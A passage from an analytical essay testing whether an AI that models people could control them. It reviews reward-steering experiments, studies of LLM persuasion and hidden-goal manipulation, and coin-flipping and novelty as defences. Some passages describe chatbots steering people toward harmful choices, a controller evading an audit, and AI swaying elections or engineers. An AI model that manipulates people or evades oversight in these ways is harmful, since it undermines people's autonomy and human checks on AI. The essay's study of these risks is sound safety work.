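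It is less clear whether people chose the target because they like patterns. RaCaS hid the other option's rewards so well that the target also yielded more reward per click in the participants' own experience. Someone with no interest in patterns could have preferred it for that reason alone. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a sense of control, ordinary reinforcement or a dislike of risk.

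RaCaS, which two doctoral students designed from a hunch, achieved almost the same result (69.8%) as the controller of Dezfouli and colleagues (70%), which had trained on simulated people for hundreds of thousands of steps. The task and pay were the same, and the participants were similar. This counts both for and against premise 3. Steering people in a narrow setting clearly doesn't take superhuman intelligence. But these results show no sign that more modelling turns a moderate influence into control, although nobody has tested a far more capable system under the same rules.

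### The people who resisted

Individual results varied widely around the 70% average. When Shani-Narkiss and colleagues ranked the 262 RaCaS participants by how strongly they favoured the target, the person in 207th place showed only a weak preference.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues say they can predict who will resist. They fit a recurrent network with only four units to people's choices, then feed it the same event over and over, such as "chose this option and got nothing", until its preference stops changing. The value where it settles is called a fixed point. They measure it in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, where 0 means indifference. In the two-option task, the fixed point was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 when a controller chose the rewards. If these figures refer to the unrewarded option, the chance of choosing it again settles at about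 44% under ordinary rewards, so people tend to switch, and at about 75% under the controller, so they tend to stay with it.

In their results, 36% of people resisted, and these people had been close to indifferent to begin with. Across everyone, the correlation between the initial fixed point and susceptibility was −0.60, with a slope of −0.86. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting value, we should expect a negative slope even when the starting value predicts nothing, because anyone whose first measurement happens to be unusually low will tend to show a larger rise the second time. If the later value were unrelated to the earlier one, the slope would be −1, which is not far from −0.86.

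The 36% figure is preliminary for now. The work appears as an abstract on the website of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and the abstract omits the number of participants and the source of the data. Its tasks match two of the three that Dezfouli and colleagues used, so it may reanalyse their data. If so, the people steered in the two-option task were not the same people who had played under ordinary rewards, and it would be unclear how anyone measured a steered person's starting point. Being listed on the website also doesn't establish full peer review, because the site includes posters from side events, such as Troper's *Attractor Momentum* (2026).

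George and colleagues also propose an audit in which an auditor would fit a small network to each user's activity log, calculate the fixed point after an unrewarded choice, and flag anyone whose value had drifted outside the natural range. The audit needs no access to the controller's code, but it does need a record of how people behave when nobody is steering them. That record is easy to get in an experiment with two squares on a screen, and hard to get for an app that has steered its users since they joined. A flag would show only that a user's behaviour had changed, which might be for good reasons of their own. A controller with information about the audit could limit its effect on users to keep their values within the range. It could also use the same measurement to identify the most susceptible people, if the prediction holds up.

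### From smiley faces to real decisions

These experiments gave the controller nearly ideal conditions. It set every reward, and nothing else during the task could compete with its influence on the participants. In the two-option task, participants who avoided the target could only choose the other square, whose rewards the controller also set. The baker has no comparable control over his customer, who may arrive with a toothache or a voucher for the shop next door.

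The participants also had little reason to resist. Each reward was worth a cent. Among those who faced RaCaS, people who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average and the rest won 24.6, so being steered cost a typical person about three cents. Nobody had told them that an algorithm was being used to influence them. With a warning, they could have tried the other option more often, especially near the end, when RaCaS had to use up its remaining rewards. Someone choosing a house or a surgeon has much more at stake and may discuss the options with other people before deciding.

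Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that the effects can be much smaller there. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because most nudges are a single change and RaCaS adjusts to a person 100 times. The gap is still a good reason not to expect the 70% to hold for everyday decisions.

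Some of the conditions limited the controller, however. Without the rule about equal rewards, it could have paid people only for choosing the target, and would surely have done better. It had only 100 rounds with each person, whereas a phone app may have years. In the trust game, participants could opt out of any round by keeping their 20 units, but the controller still made a profit by giving them reasons to take part.

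The findings probably apply best to settings that resemble the experiments, such as a video feed or a mobile game. In these settings, people make many small choices in quick succession, a company decides what follows each choice, and few users stop to ask why. This kind of influence could gradually take up a great deal of someone's time. It would be much less useful for controlling an engineer who must decide once whether to disable a safeguard, because there is no series of small rewards to train a habit. A controller would have to change the engineer's mind in some other way, most obviously by talking to them.

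## How far AI persuasion shifts beliefs and actions

A controller that can't set a person's rewards can still try to persuade them by talking to them. Language models make this inexpensive, and researchers have measured the effects on tens of thousands of people. If premise 3 is right, the more a system knows about a person, the more influence it should have over them, and with enough knowledge that influence should come close to control.

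In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a chatbot that argues for it, and rate the statement again. The effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group that nobody tried to persuade. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The average also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Someone who goes from 60 to 73 has moved as far as someone who goes from 45 to 58, but only the second has crossed the midpoint. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts these two kinds of change separately, but many of the best-known results are averages.

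### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, has led several of the main studies. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added to its persuasive effect. Most of the starting effects come from Hackenburg and colleagues' accepted manuscript.

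| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The second and third rows describe steering with a learned model. The researchers trained a second system, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained far less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar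 for the choice to matter. So a model of how people in general respond adds influence, but only a few points. This may be an underestimate, because the reward model could only choose among drafts that followed the same persuasion strategy.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from using 100 times more computing power.

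The instruction to use facts worked better than any of the psychological techniques. Two of those techniques, reframing an issue in moral terms and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening to people's own experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Chatbots were generally most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims than a source of influence.

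A conversation with GPT-4o also shifted opinions more than a fixed 200-word text it wrote, by about 9 points compared with 6.1. Unlike a fixed text, which works in an open loop, a chatbot can respond to each objection, so the result fits the earlier evidence that watching the person helps. But the conversations also contained more material, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that material from the effect of responding to the person.

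### What personal information adds

Using information about the person added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, which is the most direct answer so far to whether a better model of someone gives more influence over them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods that used people's starting opinions, their written reasons, and nine facts such as age and party. None added more than a point.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people argued assigned sides of social and political questions online against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would end up in closer agreement with their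 opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who lacked them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812).

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal facts to a human without them, so both the opponent and the information change. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily have been chance. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812/1.219) gives the effect of the facts alone, an increase of nearly 49%. The original article called this effect statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the plausible range runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The researchers now say that comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts can't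 establish that personal information gave it an extra advantage. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still repeats the old reading, presenting the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

The two studies conflict much less than their reputations suggest, because the corrected range includes both a negligible effect, like the one in the larger study, and a very large one. The effect may also differ between the two settings. Salvi and his colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't overwhelm anyone with facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more.

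Tailoring may also add little in a long conversation because the chatbot soon learns what it needs to know from what the person says. A remark about being unable to afford the rent, for example, is a better clue than the person's age. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant benefit from tailoring one-off messages either. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) accepted that better models or methods might reveal a benefit.

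Other studies also disagree about whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored political messages.

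Tests from 2026 haven't settled whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive. Yazan (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to make decisions in a fictional scenario that they knew nothing about, while an AI assistant argued against expert advice. The most persuasive version was neutral in tone and did not adapt to the person's context. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. This resembles what happened when Dezfouli and colleagues used a controller on the wrong type of learner, except that here the mismatch was worse than not tailoring at all.

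I would be wary of concluding that knowledge of a person is useless.

 

These experiments used thin profiles, usually a few demographic facts or a short questionnaire, and none tested a system with years of someone's messages. But tailoring can add much only if different people need different arguments. It adds little when the same facts move nearly everyone slightly, just as the free bun worked in both of the customer's moods.

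### Debate champions and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled, highly motivated human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

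The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. Forty-three debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

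The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. There was no sign that it understood people better than the experts did, though the slowed AI still had instructions to rely on information, and a different approach might have suited short messages better. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

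In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Much of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

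Most of the effect on opinions faded within a year. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, Save the Children donors and non-donors received a new £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The earlier study of 76,977 people found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

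### Of 100 people, how many acted?

A controller usually wants people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat about something else, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

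Of every 100 people who had the persuasive conversation in the second experiment, about 20 signed who otherwise would not have. The other 80 did what they would have done anyway, whether that was signing or not. This assumes that the chatbot put nobody off signing. If it did, it must have won over a few more than 20. The best strategy, which let the chatbot combine several techniques, raised the figure to about 24. That is a lot for a seven-minute conversation, but most people's behaviour did not change, even though signing took almost no effort.

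The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. The 0.43-point effect of personal information may therefore not apply to behaviour, because it was measured only on opinions. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that a chatbot could more easily get a sympathetic engineer to act than win over one who objects.

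Larger effects have appeared where people had little reason to prefer one option. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 61.2% of people picked a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% when sponsored products were only placed prominently in search results. More than half still picked a sponsored product when they knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products.

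In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot a hidden goal of steering people towards harmful choices. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones, like a cheap tracker whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options before and after exchanging at least ten turns with the chatbot.

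In the financial cases, people moved to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the manipulative chatbot and 28.3% with a neutral one, according to the main results. The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, so the manipulation added about 27 to 33 harmful shifts per 100 cases. In the emotional cases, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. A manipulative chatbot given a list of psychological tactics was no more effective than one given only the hidden goal.

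These numbers are troubling, especially since most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. But the choices were hypothetical, the products had no brand names to check, and nobody lost money. The experiment also can't show whether information about a participant's personality made the manipulation more effective, because every chatbot had it, including the neutral one.

### Winning an election without controlling a voter

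Small average effects can still have large consequences. Suppose a candidate is about to lose an election by 496,000 votes to 504,000. If a chatbot talks to 100,000 of the rival's supporters and 5% of them switch, the candidate gains 5,000 votes, the rival loses 5,000, and the candidate wins by 501,000 to 499,000.

As with the 20 officials, it doesn't matter which voters switch. A controller that needs one particular voter to switch has only a 5% chance of success, and none of these experiments found anything close to control of an individual. But an AI that wants a favourable law or a friendly government may be able to get it by shifting averages alone, which takes less power than premise 3 describes.

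### Growth or a ceiling

There are good reasons to expect AI to become more persuasive as it improves. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were more persuasive, and training models specifically to persuade also helped. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best options they had tested would give an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They estimated that the best combination would have an effect of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. By 2026, AI systems had beaten every group of human experts in the debating study, and developers could still give them richer personal data or better ways to use it.

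If the trend holds, making models larger would not by itself make them much more persuasive. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, going from 10.6 points to 50 would take about 25 tenfold increases. But a trend based on past models might not predict a new ability, and premise 3 is about a machine much smarter than any tested.

People who expect a ceiling on AI persuasion point to limited attention. Participants in the debating study earned about £12 an hour, and their policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a political chatbot that much time unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit AI's influence on behaviour more than the difficulty of finding the right technique. Making a chatbot more persuasive doesn't help if people never open its messages, though this isn't a problem for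 a chatbot they already consult every day.

Existing beliefs are a less certain limit. Some theories of communication hold that there are hard limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. GPT-4's significant advantage over humans in the Salvi debates disappeared on the most contentious topics, though that result had a very wide margin of error. The estimate of 26.5 points among opponents also shows that people who initially disagree can still be persuaded, at least on policy questions, though they had further to move.

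Competing messages could also limit the effect, but participants in these studies heard only one side from their persuader. In an election, the other party would reply, perhaps with an equally good chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that build the systems, since they can decide which positions their models promote. The drop to 1.9 points after ten months may partly reflect what people heard from others in that time, but forgetting would also cause a drop.

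Repeated conversations might get around some of these limits. If each monthly conversation added 13 points and 40% of the total shift survived until the next one, the shift would eventually level off at about 22 points after each conversation and fall to about 9 before the next. A controller with daily access might do better by learning which arguments have lasting effects, or it might do worse if the person got tired of the conversations and stopped replying.

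## Acting at random as a defence

The participants in these experiments had no reason to make themselves hard to predict. People can do so by leaving a choice to chance. If the bakery customer tosses a coin each morning to choose between coffee and tea, the baker can only guess her order, however well he knows her. Unlike novelty, this randomness fits within his model of her, because he knows what she might order and how likely each order is, even though he can't tell which she will order that day.

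### What a fair coin guarantees

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then show their coins. The predictor wins a penny if the coins match, and the evader wins one if they differ. An evader who picks heads 60% of the time, with no other pattern, loses 60% of the rounds to a predictor who knows this and always chooses heads. An evader who chooses by flipping a fair coin loses half the rounds.

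Let *p* be the probability that the evader shows heads and *q* the probability that the predictor guesses heads. The coins match with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If *p* is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for every value of *q*. The predictor's intelligence, records and computing power can only help it choose *q*, so a superintelligence does no better than a child. This holds only if the guess does not depend on how the coin lands.

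The mathematician John von Neumann proved a much more general result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. It covers any game between two players with a finite number of options, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Each player can choose among their options at random, using probabilities that guarantee a certain average result even against an opponent who knows those probabilities. The highest average win that one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit that the other can put on their own average loss.

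The best probabilities are not always equal. Suppose the evader pays £3 when the predictor correctly guesses heads, £1 when it correctly guesses tails, and nothing otherwise. If the evader flips a fair coin, a predictor that always guesses heads wins an average of £1.50 a round. If the evader shows heads with probability one quarter, either guess wins an average of 75p, so no predictor can average more.

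Choosing at random gives more protection when there are more options. Someone who picks one of 100 equally good hiding places at random has a 1% chance of being found by a searcher who can check only one. With two places the chance is 50%, which is little protection if the searcher needs to succeed only once.

A player who relies on the coin also cannot exploit a weak opponent, and will win only half the rounds even against someone who always guesses heads. Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter" describes the alternative, in which a character wins a similar game by reading his opponents. According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, the information theorist Claude Shannon considered his own penny-matching machine closer to Poe's method than to von Neumann's.

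### Machines that outguessed people

Shannon's machine was a simpler version of one that his colleague David Hagelbarger built at Bell Labs in the 1950s. Both sorted the game into eight situations, according to who won each of the last two rounds and whether the player repeated a move in between. Shannon's machine recorded what its human opponent did the last two times each situation came up. If the person had repeated their previous move both times, or changed it both times, the machine predicted that they would do the same again. Otherwise, it played at random, so nobody could exploit it before it found a pattern.

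The machine needed only two bits of memory for each of the eight situations. According to a book review in the South China Morning Post, those 16 bits were enough to beat "all comers". Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software. Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 in games of 100 rounds, close to the 55 to 45 that Hagelbarger reported. Their own predictor, which searched for longer patterns, beat both. They say it usually beat people too, but give no figures because the results varied so much from person to person.

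Someone who knew Shannon's rule could have beaten his machine. In each situation, the person makes the same kind of move twice, then switches when the machine predicts a third. The machine guesses at random on the next visit to that situation, and the person repeats the new kind of move to set up another switch. They always win every second visit and win half of the others, which is 75% overall, provided that they can keep track of eight situations at once. But a predictor with a longer memory would learn this strategy, because it is itself a pattern. No predictor can learn to anticipate a fair coin, although choosing moves that way wins only half the time on average.

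Knowing how a predictor works doesn't always help someone beat it. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson says he couldn't beat his own program for predicting key presses. The program was right exactly 50% of the time for one student, who said he "just used his free will". That score shows only that this program found no pattern in his typing, and a better program might have found one.

More careful studies have found weaker but still useful patterns. Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016), in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, used sequences from 30 people who had tried to produce 1,000 random heads and tails each. They modelled the probability of heads as

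P(heads) = 1/(1 + e^(−*Q*))

Here *Q* is a fixed preference plus a term for each recent choice. If the choice *k* steps back was heads, β<sub>*k*</sub> is added, and if it was tails, β<sub>*k*</sub> is subtracted. For a fair coin, every β is zero. A negative β<sub>1</sub> means the person switches too often, and a positive one means they repeat too often.

With a separate model for each person, the predictions were right 61% of the time. A single model for everyone was right only 54% of the time, because some people switched too often and others repeated too often, and these habits largely cancelled out in the pooled data. Modelling each person separately therefore nearly tripled the advantage over chance, from 4 percentage points to 11. In the largest persuasion study, personal information gave chatbots a much smaller relative benefit.

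People are no better at acting randomly when they have more options. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences* (2012), Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues asked 20 students to each produce two series of 300 random digits from 1 to 9, at one digit per second. The researchers used the patterns in one series to predict each next digit in the other. They were right 27% of the time on average and 46% in the most predictable case, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

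Patterns in the random sequences people make up can identify who produced them. *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021) compared sequences of 300 digits from 115 people. Given one pair of sequences by the same person and another pair by two different people, its method would rate the first pair as more similar about 96.5% of the time. The patterns stayed constant over a week. So someone who tries to hide from a controller by making up random choices could reveal who they are.

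*A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* supports this defence by reporting that people's sequences closely resemble those of a fair coin when researchers compare short stretches in a suitable way. A controller that sees only a few choices may therefore find little it can predict, but one that sees hundreds can use the patterns that Shteingart and Loewenstein found. Practice might not remove these patterns. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to a general method the mind uses to estimate probabilities, in which each sample depends on the one before. People made the same mistakes when they tried to imitate uneven or newly learned probabilities.

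### Using a device to choose

A coin, a die or an electronic generator removes this weakness if the controller can neither see the result in time nor influence it. If the baker sees the coin land before he chooses his own move, he knows the customer's order. If he supplied the coin, he may have rigged it. A controller who runs the customer's phone can both see and change the result of a random-number app. Many such apps also use pseudo-random algorithms, which lost to a strong enough opponent in Hibbard's game.

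The person also has to accept the first result. Suppose the customer has had coffee two days running, and the coin comes up coffee again. A third coffee doesn't feel random to her, so she tosses once more and accepts that result. This habit reduces her chance of a third coffee to one in four, so a baker who knows about it can guess tea and be right 75% of the time.

In *An anti-inductive sequence*, Viliam (2024) describes a phone app that made the same mistake. It rejected his first random PIN for repeating a digit and his second for being in ascending order. Only 5,040 of the 10,000 four-digit PINs have no repeated digit, so the first rule alone nearly halves the number a thief has to try.

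Quantum physics may provide randomness that no intelligence can predict. In the thought experiment *The Unexpected Clanging*, an AI called Omega perfectly simulates a person's thinking. A commenter suggested that the person could base an answer on a quantum measurement made a few tens of nanoseconds before the deadline. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so no signal carrying the result could reach an Omega a few tens of feet away in time. The no-cloning theorem would also prevent Omega from copying the quantum state in advance. Omega could work out that the odds were even, but not which result would occur. The commenter conceded that Omega could still sabotage the generator or the person.

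Few people need protection that strong. An ordinary die that nobody else can see is probably enough against today's systems. The harder problem is that the options in most choices are not equally good.

### What a random choice costs

Suppose one action is worth 10 to someone and the other is worth 4. Always taking the better one gives 10, while tossing a fair coin gives 7 on average, so the person loses an average of 3 per toss. In return, the controller predicts the person correctly only half the time.

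If each correct prediction lets the controller take *H* from the person, always taking the better action leaves the person with 10 − *H*, and tossing a coin leaves 7 − *H*/2 on average. The coin is better only if *H* is more than 6. When *H* is 20, tossing the coin reduces the person's average loss from 10 to 3, but when *H* is 2, it reduces their average gain from 8 to 6. In this example, taking the better action 80% of the time leaves 8.8 − 0.8*H* on average, which never beats both of the other policies.

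For most everyday choices, *H* is small or negative. When the baker predicts that his customer will order coffee, she gets her drink sooner. If she flipped a coin to make her order unpredictable, she would wait longer and drink tea half the time, although she usually prefers coffee.

People lose nothing by choosing at random when the options are equally good. In the two-square experiments, someone who tossed a coin would have chosen the target half the time on average, whatever the controller did, and would have won about 25 of the 50 one-cent rewards. Most participants who faced RaCaS, the algorithm that outperformed every other entry in the competition, chose the target far more often, and they won an average of 24.6 cents each.

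The more often someone randomises, the more value they give up. Suppose a person makes 100 choices a day between actions worth 10 and 4, and a controller can exploit just one of those choices, with *H* equal to 20. Randomising all 100 gives up 300 in value to avoid an average loss of 10, while randomising only the exploitable choice gives up 3. But the person has to know which choice that is, and a competent controller has good reason to hide it.

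### Animals that dodge

Many prey animals face the same trade-off when they flee. In 1970, the biologists Humphries and Driver described unpredictable escape as "protean" defence, after Proteus, the Greek god who changed shape to avoid capture. An animal that zigzags covers less ground than one that runs straight, but a predator can't aim at where it will be next. Most animals need to accept this disadvantage only for the few seconds of an attack. In "Protean primates" (1997), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to people and other primates, and argued that evolution had favoured unpredictability in social competition too.

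Some animals may keep moving unpredictably for longer because they can't tell when an attack is coming. *Fine-scale changes in speed and altitude suggest protean movements* suggests that this is why homing pigeons keep varying their speed and height, which looks inefficient. Researchers working in the same area had recorded 15 attacks by birds of prey in 27 flights. Sea urchins, by contrast, move in straighter and more predictable lines when they detect a predatory snail, according to *The scent of fear makes sea urchins go ballistic*. The snail is slow and follows them, so speed probably helps them more than unpredictability.

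Experiments on whether unpredictability protects prey have given mixed results. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* describes earlier studies in which people hunted targets on a screen or in virtual reality. In one, they caught predictable targets more often than protean (unpredictable) ones. In another, protean movement made people less accurate only when combined with predictable movement, and some complex but regular paths, such as spirals, also reduced their accuracy.

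Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, tested 28 blue acara cichlids, a predatory fish, in a tank with artificial prey that a robot moved from below with magnets. Each fish had 20 trials. For half the fish, the prey always fled at the same angle to the fish's approach, and for the rest the angle was random in each trial.

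The fish caught unpredictable prey as quickly as predictable prey. Those facing predictable prey adjusted their speed before the prey moved, approaching faster when they expected it to flee directly away. Those facing random prey couldn't do this, so they approached at a medium speed and accelerated harder when the prey fled at a sharp angle. This is similar to the baker's free bun, which worked whatever mood his customer was in. Acting at random hides which option someone will take, but it helps little if the opponent has a response that works well enough against all of them.

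Protean behaviour may still help prey in conditions the experiment didn't test. The prey chose a random direction only once and then swam slowly in a straight line, which gave the fish time to correct their course. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou expect unpredictability to work better against predators that ambush their prey and can't change direction after they strike, and note that the extra acceleration may tire a predator in a longer chase. Similarly, a controller that has to commit in advance is more vulnerable to randomness than one that can watch and adjust.

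### Where chance gives no protection

A person who flips a coin can still choose only among the options available. If a controller can reduce the value of two options from 10 and 4 to 1 each, it doesn't matter how the person chooses. The baker could do this by raising the price of every drink, without predicting anyone's order.

Some controllers can also respond to the odds without knowing the outcome. In Newcomb's paradox, a Predictor offers someone a box containing $1,000 and a second box, which contains $1,000,000 only if the Predictor expects the person to leave the first one behind. Someone in Aaronson's class asked whether tossing a coin would get round this. He assumed that if the person takes only the second box with probability *p*, the Predictor fills it with the same probability. The average payment is then

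1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

Expected earnings are highest when *p* is 1. A fair coin earns $500,500 on average, about half as much as always leaving the $1,000 behind, even though the Predictor can't tell how the coin will land. *The Unexpected Clanging* describes a similar problem. Omega hides a monkey in one of two boxes, and a person estimates the probability that the monkey is in the first box. Whatever positive number they settle on, Omega has made the true probability half as large.

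Randomising also does little against a controller that cares only about averages. If 1,000 customers each tossed a coin between coffee and tea, the baker would still know almost exactly how much coffee to buy. In the election example, the candidate who was losing by 496,000 votes to 504,000 would win if her rival's supporters tossed coins, because about 252,000 of them would switch to her. Tossing coins would stop a chatbot from influencing those voters, but it would help the candidate far more than the chatbot could.

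The 20 officials would also do worse by acting at random. If each tossed a coin to decide whether to sign the document, the chance that all 20 would refuse would be less than one in a million. They would be much safer if they all always refused, because the controller would get no signatures even though it could predict their behaviour perfectly.

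## Acting in new ways as a defence

If the customer tosses a coin to choose between coffee and tea, the baker's model still covers both outcomes. If she does something the model leaves out, he may have no probability for it and no idea which sign or smell would encourage or prevent it. Part (a) of the reply relies on this gap in the model, and part (c) is that continually acting outside the model is too burdensome.

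### New to whom?

Suppose the customer orders hot chocolate for the first time in her life. The order is new to her, but the baker may well have expected it, because he has watched hundreds of people switch from coffee to chocolate in November. Now suppose she pays for a stranger's breakfast, as she has done every month for years in another town. This isn't new to her, but it is new to the baker's model if he has never seen anyone do it. If she invents a way of making bread that nobody has tried, it is new to the world, and also to the baker's model unless he thought of it first.

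Novelty in itself protects a person only if the behaviour is new to the controller's model, not just to the person. Someone who moves abroad or takes up pottery to escape a controller may be doing what it has already observed in 10,000 other people. A private routine can protect them better than either change, as long as it stays private.

Novelty works because a model's predictions come from past data, and many models can fit the same data but make different predictions about situations it doesn't cover. Suppose the baker sells 60 cups of tea at 10°C and two fewer for every extra degree, and his records stop at 25°C. A straight line fits the records perfectly but predicts sales of minus 10 cups at 45°C. A smarter baker would see that this is impossible, but he still couldn't learn from the records what people drink in such heat. Similarly, the controllers that Dezfouli and colleagues trained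 lost most of their effect when used on a different type of learner from the one they were trained on.

A well-designed model also reserves some probability for behaviour it doesn't list. The baker might allow 1% for "something else" and be right about how often people surprise him, but still not know how to respond. A controller that recognises a surprise can stop and gather more information, or use a cruder method, such as locking the door. Novelty therefore protects people most when the controller doesn't notice that its model has stopped working.

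### Popper and tomorrow's discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some novelty cannot be predicted. He was arguing against "historicism", the view that scientific laws of history allow people to predict its next stages. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, sets out his argument. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that no scientific theory of historical development can predict the future course of history, so historicism fails.

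Popper defended the claim about knowledge by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If the baker could write down today the recipe he will discover tomorrow, he would already have discovered it. He can predict that someone will find a better recipe, but not what will be in it. Popper accepted that this argument is not a logical proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

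The weak point is the word "own". A controller has to predict people's discoveries rather than its own, and it may already have made the same ones. A maths teacher can often predict what a class will work out by Friday. Similarly, if a machine has already found the baker's recipe and has a record of which ingredients he is trying, it may be able to predict his discovery.

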